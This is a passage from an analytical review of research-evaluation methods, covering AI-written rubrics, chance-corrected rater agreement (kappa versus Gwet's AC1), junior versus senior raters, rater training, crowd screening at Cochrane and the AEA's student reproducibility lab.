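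*DoGBench (2026)* reports a more favourable figure for software documentation. Its AI-written rubrics covered 90.9% of 242 criteria that the software's maintainers had approved, and experts often agreed with extra criteria they had not thought of themselves. However, a model had drafted the approved criteria from the maintainers' comments, which may have made the two lists more alike.

A rubric that covers the right topics may still not be good enough to use as a reward. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had expert rubrics. They then had a model edit answers to pass every item of an AI-written rubric, and scored the edited answers on the experts' items. Edits that followed rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve the expert scores, and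 edits that followed Claude Opus 5's rubrics improved them slightly. Edits designed to fail the AI-written items lowered the expert scores substantially. This suggests that an AI-written rubric can help detect work that has got worse, but a system that learns to satisfy it may not produce work that experts rate much higher.

As a compromise, AI can draft the rubric and a senior rater can edit it, as Lee and colleagues did. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had people write every item from scratch, because reviewers who start with a model's draft may anchor on it. Starace and colleagues found AI-written drafts for PaperBench hard to review because the rubrics were so complex. An editor also probably has more trouble noticing a missing item than a bad one, and missing items were a large part of the problem in *RubricBench*.

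### How small should the items be?

Sharma and colleagues wrote rubrics for 101 requests of the kind that people give to AI research assistants. Each rubric has 20 to 43 items, for a total of 2,593. One person drafted the request and its rubric, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. For example, in the rubric for a request about the effects of social media, a vague early item called for "a few key areas" of impact, and the final version required at least five areas of society and listed examples. Raters no longer have to agree on what "a few" means, but someone had to choose five, and a response that covers four areas very well cannot get full credit for that item.

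The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request and a little over one hour per item. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each one. Generalists can evidently write detailed rubrics for broad questions, but it is less clear that they could do so for a specialised study, given the trouble Starace and colleagues had training writers.

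Splitting a rubric into smaller items does not always improve grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using AI models to grade open-ended responses, including essays and answers about biology. Error was the average gap between the AI's score and an expert's, as a share of the scale. Giving the grader one whole rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline AI graders. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than the simpler approaches. In several cases, the AI grader with the whole rubric matched or beat non-experts, though that comparison was a small pilot.

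These results are more consistent with PaperBench than they first appear. Dev and colleagues' graders had to match an expert's score for a whole response, which can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. In PaperBench, whether a script ran does not depend on the rest of the paper. Splitting therefore seems safest when each item can be answered independently, and those are also the items junior raters would judge.

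The right size for a rubric item also depends on the grader. Dev and colleagues suggest that an itemised list may help smaller models, or any model facing a long set of criteria. Starace and colleagues merged PaperBench's lower branches so that their AI grader scored a whole group of items at once. For one attempt, this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score, but they also saw cases where it worked badly. They expect that more reliable graders will need less splitting. Junior raters may need more, because the 15-minute limit for PaperBench's items was set for an expert who already knew the paper.

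AI-written rubrics tend to have more items than expert ones. On one of the four datasets in *Rubricon (2026)*, experts wrote 7.4 items per rubric on average, and six AI methods produced between 9.3 and 26.7. Extra items take longer to grade and can shift the score towards whatever is easiest to list. Only 566 of PaperBench's 8,316 end items, about 7%, concern whether results match. In its largest rubric, 1,815 of 1,963 items concern whether something ran. If all 1,963 counted equally, running the code would be worth 92% of the score and matching the results about 1%. Weights are meant to prevent this, so the more finely a rubric is split, the more its score depends on the person who sets the weights.

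## Do experts agree more on the checkable parts?

A rubric is of little use if raters mark the same item differently, and reviewers have long disagreed about papers as a whole. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores reflected differences between manuscripts. The average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report less agreement, and giving larger studies more weight lowered the average intraclass correlation to 0.23.

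Agreement is no higher in more recent studies. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between two reviewers of the same abstract at a 2023 neuroscience conference, where 589 authors scored one another's abstracts. Reviewers of grant proposals also disagree, and Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found that most of the factors they examined had only small effects.

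One hopeful explanation is that reviewers agree about a paper's facts but disagree about its importance, and a single overall score mixes the two. If so, raters who score each part separately should agree much more on the checkable parts.

### Soundness and excitement at ACL 2023

In 2023, the ACL conference replaced its overall recommendation with a five-point score for soundness and a nine-point score for excitement. Authors had often complained that reviewers rejected solid work for being unsurprising or too niche. ACL argued that a reviewer who gives only one recommendation inevitably mixes such preferences with judgments about quality. The organisers wanted to publish every sound paper, at least in a secondary volume called Findings, and to reserve the main conference for the most exciting ones. They also hoped that authors would spend their replies to reviewers on soundness, where an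 argument might change a reviewer's mind.

*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement on 3,847 submissions, each with three reviewers. It used the full soundness and excitement scales and also converted each score into a yes-or-no verdict, counting 3 or more as sound and 3.5 or more as exciting. Raw agreement here is the share of papers on which all three reviewers gave the same verdict.

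| | Soundness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, all papers | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Raw agreement, 1,805 accepted papers | 77.3% | 37.1% |
| Raw agreement, 2,042 rejected papers | 37.4% | 49.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, yes-or-no verdicts | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, full scale | 0.318 | 0.311 |

(The 37.4% is probably a misprint for about 33%, which is what the overall figure and the chairs' breakdown of verdicts both imply.)

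Reviewers' raw agreement was 10 percentage points higher for soundness than for excitement, and among accepted papers it was twice as high. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that "it helps to ask more specific questions with more objective criteria". But alpha, which corrects for chance, was practically the same for both scores, and among rejected papers reviewers agreed more about excitement than about soundness.

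Most of the gap in agreement between soundness and excitement comes from how often reviewers said yes. The breakdown of verdicts implies that about 73% of individual soundness verdicts were positive, compared with 43% for excitement. If reviewers had given verdicts at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 41% of papers for soundness and 26% for excitement. Actual agreement was higher than that by about 13 points for soundness and 17 for excitement.

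The 77.3% for accepted papers is even less impressive. Reviewers called these papers sound about 91.5% of the time, and random verdicts at that rate would be unanimous for about 77% of papers. We can't tell from this figure whether reviewers can recognise unsound work, because the chairs had already used the scores to decide what to accept, which left few papers with poor soundness scores in the group.

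The split did not produce more consistent scores than the old system. Two related conferences that still used one overall score, EMNLP 2022 and EACL 2023, had alphas of 0.318 and 0.348, though this is only a rough comparison because their papers and reviewers were different. At ACL, the two new scores had a correlation of 0.68. Some correlation is expected, since people rarely find unsound work exciting, but reviewers may also have given higher soundness scores to papers they liked. Rogers and colleagues report a lot of confusion about what the scores meant and expect agreement to improve as reviewers get used to them.

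Soundness at ACL was also not a checkable component under the four tests. Reviewers read the paper and judged whether its claims had enough support, but they weren't asked to rerun code or recompute a margin of error. ACL said they could judge soundness more objectively than excitement "as long as the reviewers have sufficient expertise". The experiment is therefore evidence more about splitting one broad judgment into two narrower ones than about assigning checks to raters.

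The organisers of NIPS 2016 asked reviewers to score technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity separately, partly to steer discussion towards "facts" rather than "opinion" (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017, *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*). Reviewers could also flag a fatal flaw, and at least one reviewer did so for 32% of papers. The conference had no reference answers, so nobody can say how many of the flags were right, even though a fatal flaw sounds like something that is either there or not.

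### Are the criticisms correct, and do they matter?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked narrower questions. They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, to judge 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and AI models wrote the others. The scientists rated the criticisms, not the papers, so "correct" means that a criticism was valid, and a paper with many correct criticisms may be a bad one.

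Kim and colleagues studied individual criticisms partly because verdicts on whole papers are noisy. They cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

The scientists first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated the criticism significant, marginally significant or not significant. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence or reasoning for it. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers.

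| Question | Criticisms compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Correctness, human-written | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correctness, AI-written | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significance, all | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Significance, human-written | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Significance, AI-written | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
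| Sufficient evidence, all | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Sufficient evidence, human-written | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Sufficient evidence, AI-written | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, is another chance-corrected measure. The scientists' raw agreement and AC1 were both far higher for correctness and evidence than for significance, which fits the case for splitting the evaluation. Kappa gives the opposite order for human-written criticisms, with 0.12 for correctness and 0.34 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and conclude that significance is the most subjective of the three, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure.

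### Why kappa and AC1 disagree

The published figures let us reconstruct the verdicts on the 568 human-written criticisms. The comparison of significance included only the 470 criticisms that both scientists considered correct. Raw agreement on correctness was 84.7%, or 481 criticisms, so both scientists rejected 11 and they disagreed on the other 87. The table assumes that the 87 divide as evenly as possible, which is consistent with the published coefficients.

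| | Scientist B: correct | Scientist B: not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientist A: correct** | 470 | 44 |
| **Scientist A: not correct** | 43 | 11 |

Each scientist accepted about 90.4% of the criticisms. Two people who accepted that share at random would agree on

p_e = 0.904 × 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.096 ≈ 0.826

of them, so

κ = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 0.12.

The scientists' agreement was about 2 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 17. For significance, the same calculation, working backwards from the published kappa, gives a chance level of about 40%. Their agreement was 60%, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

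AC1 has the same form, but a different quantity takes the place of p_e:

AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here p_o is raw agreement and π is the average share of items that the raters accept. For the same table, γ = 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 ≈ 0.174, and AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) ≈ 0.81.

Gwet reasons that raters are sure about some items and, in effect, toss a coin on the rest. Two raters agree half the time when at least one of them tosses a coin, so chance agreement, γ, is half the share of items on which this happens. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when raters accept half the items and falls towards 0 as they accept nearly all of them.

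The two corrections, kappa and AC1, therefore move in opposite directions as faults become rarer. Suppose raw agreement stays at 85%. If the raters accept half the items, kappa and AC1 are both 0.70. If they accept 90%, kappa falls to 0.17 and AC1 rises to 0.82.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 subtracts γ from the raters' agreement even though γ is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. Two raters who each accepted 90% of items at random would have an AC1 of 0.78. If they disagreed as often as those rates allow, never both rejecting the same item, AC1 would still be 0.76, while kappa would be −0.11. Vach and Gerke also warn against describing AC1 with the labels that other statisticians proposed for kappa, as Kim and colleagues do when they call 0.82 "almost perfect". The scientists' AC1 for human-written criticisms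 was 0.81, and random verdicts would have given about 0.79.

One argument for AC1 is that kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments, which is a plain fact about the trial. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that researchers should use AC1.

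Their counts can also support the opposite conclusion. One evaluator found no community trials, while the other two found four and six. Since the three agreed on 48 trials, the lists of four and six can have had only one trial in common. These raters were unreliable at identifying community trials, and the kappa of 0.04 reflects that better than the AC1 of 0.88.

The same study suggests that evaluators can disagree even on factual questions. They gave the same answer about the type of main outcome in only 39% of trials. They agreed on 87% of trials (kappa 0.74, AC1 0.75) when they sorted them into good and poor using a published scale that awards points for randomisation, blinding and the handling of dropouts. Kappa and AC1 are close because good and poor trials were both common. Zec and colleagues also think their evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise unusual trial designs, which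 is a worry for any plan that relies on junior raters.

### Do raters agree on the faults?

People checking research often need to know whether a second rater will agree when the first finds a fault. Calculations from the reconstructed table show that when one scientist accepted a human-written criticism, the other did too 92% of the time. When one rejected it, the other agreed only 20% of the time, compared with about 10% if the second scientist had rejected criticisms at random.

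The wording of the question may partly explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked whether a criticism was "correct and clearly stated", which is two questions, and told the scientists to answer no if they had any slight doubt. Kim and colleagues held no training session. One scientist may have rejected a valid point for being vague while another accepted it.

The scientists agreed much more about faults in AI-written criticisms. Both rejected 25 of these and they disagreed on 42, so when one rejected a criticism, the other did too 54% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance. Kappa for these criticisms was higher for correctness (0.47) than for significance (0.22), which is consistent with the case for splitting the evaluation.

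One possible reason is the format. The AI reviewers had to state a single claim and support it with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources, whereas the human reviewers wrote however they liked. A quotation gives both scientists the same evidence to check. But the models' mistakes may have been more obvious, and 67 disputed or rejected criticisms is a small sample. A fair test would put human criticisms into the same format.

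If the format is what helped, how easy a component is to check depends partly on how authors present their work. Asking them to link each claim to a line of code or a page of a source could make junior raters more consistent, even without more expertise.

### Agreement cannot show whether raters catch faults

Raters can agree and still be wrong, as the two students were when they passed scripts that only printed stored numbers. Correcting agreement scores for chance does not solve this problem.

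Suppose that in five of 100 papers, the code does not do what the text describes. Ana and Ben each catch four of these five papers but miss a different one. They also wrongly fail five good papers each, none of them the same. Cleo and Max miss all five faulty papers and wrongly fail the same five good ones, perhaps because both misread the same instruction.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Faulty papers caught by each rater |
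|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 88% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 4 of 5 |
| Cleo and Max | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |

An organiser who chose raters by any of these three measures would hire Cleo and Max.

To find out whether junior raters can take over a check, the organiser needs to give them papers with known faults and count how many faults they catch and how many good papers they wrongly fail. If faults are rare, an ordinary sample will contain too few to measure the detection rate precisely. If raters catch four out of five faults, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If 5% of papers are faulty, finding 50 faults would mean carefully checking about 1,000 papers. Planting 50 faults in papers that have already passed a careful check takes much less work, though planted faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

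## Do junior raters give the same answers as senior ones?

It takes less preparation to have junior and senior raters answer the same items about the same papers, and count how often their answers match, than to plant faults. But the senior's answer is then the reference, so a mismatch can also mean that the senior was wrong.

### One senior and two juniors

Király and colleagues divided the reading for their review of machine-learning papers between one academic with over 15 years' experience and two juniors with postgraduate experience. Each paper had two independent readers, and each pair of readers shared 46 or 47 papers.

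| | Senior and junior 1 | Senior and junior 2 | Juniors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw agreement, ten items | 78.9% | 75.4% | 89.8% |
| Kappa: gives confidence intervals | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Kappa: compares with a state-of-the-art baseline | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Kappa: compares with uninformed guessing | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

A rater can see whether a paper gives a confidence interval, a range around a result that allows for chance variation, and all three pairs of raters agreed fairly well on this item. To judge whether a paper compares its method with the state of the art, a rater has to know what the state of the art is. On that item, the juniors agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the senior.

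The juniors agreed with each other about equally well on these two items (kappas of 0.72 and 0.67), so an organiser who saw only their forms would have thought the items about equally safe to delegate. But juniors can agree with each other and still differ from a senior, because they may share the same gap in knowledge or the same reading of the question.

Király and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the lack of an agreed definition of a state-of-the-art baseline. Some reviewers were also more lenient when a paper used a widely accepted baseline without describing it as one. The three reviewers still disagreed about two papers after all of them had read both. In both cases, the senior reviewer found neither a state-of-the-art baseline nor a reasonable alternative. One junior thought the paper had a state-of-the-art baseline, and the other thought it had a reasonable alternative.

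The gap in mean agreement is probably somewhat exaggerated. Two of the form's questions apply only if a paper lacks a state-of-the-art baseline, so one disagreement about the baseline produced three mismatches out of ten. The kappa of 0.14 on whether a paper made a comparison with uninformed guessing may also be low partly because only 9% of papers did.

The study had only three reviewers and no ground truth, so readers cannot separate the effect of seniority from one academic's strictness. When two reviewers disagreed, the third also read the paper and the majority answer stood, so two juniors with the same habit could outvote the senior.

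### What kind of junior?

Juniors differ in background, and this can matter more than their lack of seniority. *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma* (Virgili, Michelessi and colleagues, 2017) applied a reporting checklist to 106 studies of eye scans. A senior researcher rated every paper on 31 yes-or-no items, and each of three juniors rated about a third of the papers. One was a resident in eye medicine trained in assessing diagnostic studies. Another was a glaucoma specialist with little of that training. The third was a pharmacology researcher with no clinical experience, who had worked on systematic reviews (which collect and combine all the studies on a question) but not on reviews of diagnostic tests.

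| Raw agreement with the senior | Resident | Glaucoma specialist | Pharmacology researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a registration number | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Explains how missing data were handled | 94% | 74% | 19% |
| States the test's intended use | 97% | 60% | 33% |
| Discusses implications for practice | 100% | 66% | 36% |
| Kappa, all items together | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The resident matched the senior on hard items as well as easy ones. All three juniors did well on registration, but only two of the 106 papers gave a registration number, so a rater who always answered "no" would have done well too.

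The item on missing data was harder to judge than it looks, because authors rarely said whether any data were missing, and raters often had to compare the number of patients enrolled with the number analysed. Agreement of 19% on a yes-or-no item is far worse than guessing, so the pharmacology researcher was probably applying a different rule fairly consistently. One more sentence of instruction might have fixed much of the problem. The team had written guidance and tried it out on five papers, but this was evidently not enough. Since there was only one junior of each kind, we can't be sure that background explains the differences.

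*An instrument to assess the statistical intensity of medical research papers* reports a similar pattern for a 63-item form that records a paper's statistical content. A junior biostatistician's scores matched a senior biostatistician's with an intraclass correlation of 0.94. The figure was 0.91 for a senior medical researcher and 0.84 for a junior one.

### Eight hours of training

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, has a tool for rating the risk that a trial's design distorted its results. Raters mark this risk of bias as low, high or unclear on several items. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) tested whether training helps beginners use the tool.

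Four doctoral students in physical therapy, who had not rated trials before, rated 56 trials of treatments for knee pain. Two experienced raters also rated the trials, and their agreed verdicts served as the reference. All four students attended a one-hour lecture. Two of them, chosen at random, then received written rules, rated ten practice papers and discussed their answers with one of the experienced raters. Training for these two students took about eight hours in total.

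Intensive training helped most with incomplete outcome data, an item about whether patients who dropped out could have distorted the result. After the students discussed their ratings with each other, kappa with the experienced raters was 0.10 for those who had only heard the lecture and 0.62 for those trained intensively. Intensive training also raised kappa by 0.30 for allocation concealment, an item about whether staff enrolling patients could foresee the next patient's treatment.

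The students needed little help judging whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Kappa was 0.81 after the lecture and 0.90 after the full training. The trained pair also came closer to the reference on three other items: how the trial produced its random order, whether therapists knew the treatment, and whether the people measuring the outcome knew it. But those gains were small enough to be due to chance.

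How well the students in a pair agreed with each other did not reliably predict how well they agreed with the experienced raters. The trained students agreed perfectly with each other about whether the people measuring the outcome knew the treatment, but their kappa with the experienced raters was 0.41, the lowest for any item. When the students with minimal training rated separately, their kappa with each other never exceeded 0.38, but the verdicts they reached together about whether patients knew the treatment were close to the reference.

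The written rules may explain much of the improvement. According to the study's protocol, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (da Costa, Resta and colleagues, 2014), the rules for incomplete outcome data included drop-out rates that counted as low or high risk, so students no longer had to decide how many drop-outs were too many. The researchers based some rules partly on their own experience. One rule treated keeping patients and therapists unaware of the treatment as necessary in every trial, whereas Cochrane recommends first asking whether it matters for the outcome.

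The experienced raters used these same rules, and one of them trained the students, so the gain partly reflects how well the students learned one team's conventions. Teaching those conventions is useful if the aim is to apply a senior rater's decisions to hundreds of papers, but the gain does not show that the decisions were right. Each group had only two students, so individual ability could also explain some of the difference.

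### When the item itself is unclear

A shorter training session did not visibly improve agreement between raters in a study of radiomics, the extraction of measurements from medical scans. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues (2023) had six raters score 33 papers with a 16-item form. Three of the raters first went through one example paper with an experienced rater, and the other three had no training. Agreement on the total score, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.30 in the trained group and 0.55 in the untrained group. The margins of error overlap, so the training may not have caused the lower agreement.

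Experience with the form did not clearly improve agreement either. When Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues compared raters of equal experience across the two groups, the intraclass correlation was 0.26 for novices, 0.61 for those with some experience and 0.35 for the most experienced. The most experienced raters only had to have used the form at least three times, and the six raters had been in their jobs for three to eight years, so the study did not compare students with professors.

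Three more raters scored 17 of the papers twice, a month apart. The most experienced rater gave almost identical totals both times (0.99). Experience may lead a rater to read an unclear item the same way each time, but another rater can still read it differently.

The raters complained most about the wording. For example, "imaging at multiple time points" could mean several scans during one examination or scans taken months apart. Kappa for that item was −0.10 among the trained raters and 0.54 among the untrained ones. Even a better or more senior rater can't tell which meaning the item's writer intended, so someone has to rewrite the item.

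### First-time reviewers with a checklist

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested something close to the proposed split. They wanted juniors to take over simple checks that reviewers often neglect, so senior reviewers could concentrate on questions that need their expertise.

They recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial manuscript. Each completed online training and checked one manuscript, and was told to take no more than 30 minutes on the check. An online tool divided eight reporting items into smaller yes-or-no points. The juniors also checked whether the main outcome in the manuscript was the one the researchers had registered. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers provided the reference answers.

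The juniors classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' ordinary peer review of the same manuscripts. This difference is less impressive than it sounds because the journals' reviewers had not been asked to check these items, and Chauvin and colleagues treated any item a reviewer didn't mention as one the reviewer had judged adequately reported. The reference raters found no fault in 650 of the 1,071 cases, so someone who flagged nothing would have averaged 5.46.

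However, the juniors caught 352 of the 421 faults (84%), while ordinary peer review caught 19%. They also raised 241 false alarms, about 40% of their flags. Most of the false alarms came from a few items.

| Item | Faulty reports that juniors caught | Adequate reports that juniors passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 95% |
| Method of producing the random order | 76% | 85% |
| Allocation concealment | 82% | 72% |
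| Change of main outcome | 61% | 77% |
| Flow of participants through the trial | 92% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 8% |

On harms, the juniors caught 97% of the faults, but they did so by flagging nearly every manuscript. The instructions probably caused many of the false alarms. The tool marked an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, whereas the reference raters did so only if the gap would seriously hinder a systematic review. The juniors were not asked to judge which omissions mattered, as the experienced raters did, so a junior could follow the checklist correctly and still be counted as wrong.

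### Copying out results

Systematic reviewers must also copy results out of each paper, a task called data extraction that seems well suited to juniors. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found two studies that compared people with different levels of experience, and none that tested training.

In one study, by Horton and colleagues, people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in roughly a quarter of cases. Those who had done the fewest extractions took 200 minutes on average, and those who had done the most took 163.

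In the other study, by Tendal and colleagues, pairs of experienced methodologists calculated nearly the same treatment effect for 61% of trials, compared with 46% for pairs of PhD students. There was no reference answer, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The two studies' results may differ because calculating an effect involves choosing an outcome and a time point as well as copying numbers. Mathes and colleagues expect detailed written instructions to reduce errors in such choices.

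Adding a second extractor may reduce errors more than using a senior one. Mathes and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one person extracted the data and another checked them. This produced about 22% more errors than having two people extract the data independently, although independent extraction took 49 minutes longer.

### Screening by volunteers

Cochrane also uses volunteers, who need no relevant background. On its Cochrane Crowd website, they read the title and abstract of a paper and decide whether it describes a randomised trial. Noel‐Storr (2019) explains in *Working with a new kind of team* that volunteers first practise on 20 records. Four matching verdicts in a row settle a record, and the rest, about 15%, are escalated to a more experienced screener, who decides.

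Noel‐Storr compared the crowd's verdicts on 6,041 records with experts' verdicts. The crowd missed four trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, so it found 99.1% of the trials and rejected 99.0% of the rest. Many of the volunteers work or study in health, which probably helps. Noel‐Storr warns that subjective questions will not work well and that "there must be a right and a wrong answer".

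Several people have to look at each record because one person alone misses more. In a randomised experiment with 280 participants on the same website, single reviewers missed 13 percent of relevant studies (Koenig, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*).

The crowd's results were less consistent when the question was whether a study belonged in a particular review. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers found 105 of the 109 relevant studies for four reviews, but they also kept about 28% of the irrelevant records. That still saves a good deal of senior time, since an expert would have to read about 4,000 records instead of 14,299.

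For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, the crowd found only 109 of the 123 eligible studies. The reviewers suggest that the types of participants the review required made the studies harder to recognise, and that five practice records were too few.

### Where training closes the gap

*Impact of Evidence‐Based Dentistry Education on Dental Students' Critical Appraisal Skills* (de Mendonça, da Mata and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest item-by-item evidence on training. About 80 dental students used Cochrane's tool on two trials, before and after 4.5 or 16 hours of teaching. The experts' answers came from published Cochrane reviews.

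| Item | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Method of producing the random order | 50% | 91% |
| Allocation concealment | 43% | 67% |
| Whether patients and staff knew the treatment | 31% | 77% |
| Whether those measuring the outcome knew it | 22% | 67% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 28% | 57% |
| Selective reporting of results | 19% | 40% |
| Other sources of bias | 12% | 11% |

After training, students gave twice as many correct answers, 650 out of 1,113 instead of 325, but they also left fewer blank, 35 instead of 416. Among the answers they gave, the share that were correct rose less, from 47% to 60%. The longer course was no better than the shorter one. The study had no untrained comparison group, and students saw the same two trials both times, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

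Junior raters come closest to senior ones when judging whether a paper states something specific, such as a registration number, a confidence interval or the method of producing the random order. They may need a few hours of training to learn what to look for. The experts based one of their answers about allocation concealment on unpublished information, so even a perfectly trained student would have had to guess that answer.

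Training with written rules can narrow the gap between junior and senior raters when raters need to know where to look or how much is too much. The best example is incomplete outcome data, on which da Costa and colleagues' students improved greatly once they had drop-out thresholds. The dental students improved too, but still got more than 40% of their answers wrong or left them unsettled. Whether the gap closes probably depends on how much of the senior raters' judgment is written into the rules.

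No study here shows that training closes the gap between junior and senior raters on questions that a rule cannot settle in advance. For "Other sources of bias", students have to notice any problem that the rest of the form misses, and their results did not improve with training. The task is similar to naming every misleading cue in a lie-detection dataset. It is also hard to write a rule for choosing a state-of-the-art baseline, because the right choice changes as a field advances.

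Senior raters may also disagree with each other on questions that require judgment. In *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study*, two statistical raters agreed well about whether 95 papers reported items such as coefficients and confidence intervals. They agreed much less about whether the variables were scaled appropriately, so a junior rater would have no single expert answer to match on that question.

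## Can junior or assisted raters reproduce results?

A rater who reruns a paper's analysis can check the result against the published number without asking a senior rater for the right answer. But people use "reproducing a result" for three different tasks, and a junior rater who does one well may do another badly.

Re-running means running the authors' code on their data and comparing the output with the paper. Code review means reading the code for mistakes, including those that don't stop it from running. Robustness testing means changing the analysis in ways other researchers would find reasonable, to see whether the result holds. For the invented lie detector, re-running the code would confirm the 94%, reviewing it might reveal the dropped short replies, and testing robustness would mean putting those replies back or training the probe on different statements.

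Re-running comes closest to passing the four tests for a checkable component. Code review is less clear-cut, because a rater can confirm a mistake once someone has found it, but no procedure guarantees finding it. Robustness testing takes judgment from the start, since someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

### The American Economic Association's student lab

Undergraduates at Cornell University already re-run code on a large scale. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell as its first data editor in 2018. He set up the LDI Replication Lab, where students check the data and code behind papers that the AEA's journals have conditionally accepted. Routine checks began in 2019, and the lab now handles about 400 articles a year. By the AEA Data Editor's latest count, 201 undergraduates have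 taken part, and the lab has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts.

Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022) report in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* that applicants to the lab need some experience with the kind of statistical software economists use, but they don't have to be good programmers or study economics. In two recruitment rounds, the lab picked 21 of 48 applicants. At the end of 2021, pay started at $13.45 an hour, and work was limited to 10 hours a week during term.

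Training takes about 20 hours and includes three practice cases. The first is a fake article with a single table, whose code fails because it needs an add-on that the instructions do not mention. The second is a real article with some of its code missing, and students must notice that nothing in the files produces certain figures. The third uses confidential Scandinavian records, so students write their report without running any code. The lab keeps more than 90% of trainees for at least a semester. Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard, in *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, estimate that students acquire many of the skills they need within about five articles.

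A check then goes through these steps:

1. The lab gives the paper to the next available student, whatever that student's experience.
2. The student reads the paper, the authors' instructions and the list of files, and records whether the authors explain where all the data came from, cite them properly and include all the code. This can be one of the longest steps, because some papers combine several dozen datasets.
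3. The student writes a preliminary report. Senior members of the lab may then discuss whether the student has the skills, software, data and computing power to continue. They sometimes pass the case to a more experienced student or an outside partner, but it usually stays where it is.
4. The student obtains any missing data, runs the code as instructed, and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures.
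5. The student writes up what worked, what failed and what the authors should fix, using a template and a bank of standard comments.
6. A more experienced student reviews the report, and then the data editor reviews it before the lab sends it to the authors.
7. If the authors have to resubmit, the same student checks the new version where possible.

Students also check whether the authors have the right to publish the data and whether the files contain obvious personal information, according to the LDI Replication Lab's training manual.

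Even this work involves some judgment. A student may have to decide whether a program that has run for three days is slow or stuck, or whether the authors' instructions require an unreasonable amount of copying by hand. Students bring such questions to twice-weekly meetings, which the data editor usually attends, and answer more of them on their own as they gain experience.

A typical case stays with a student for 10 to 14 days. At 10 hours a week during term, that is at most 14 to 20 hours, and often less, because students may have several cases open while they wait for code to run or for access to data. Vilhuber and colleagues report days instead of hours, and they doubt that time per paper would usefully measure students' progress, since papers differ so much in difficulty.

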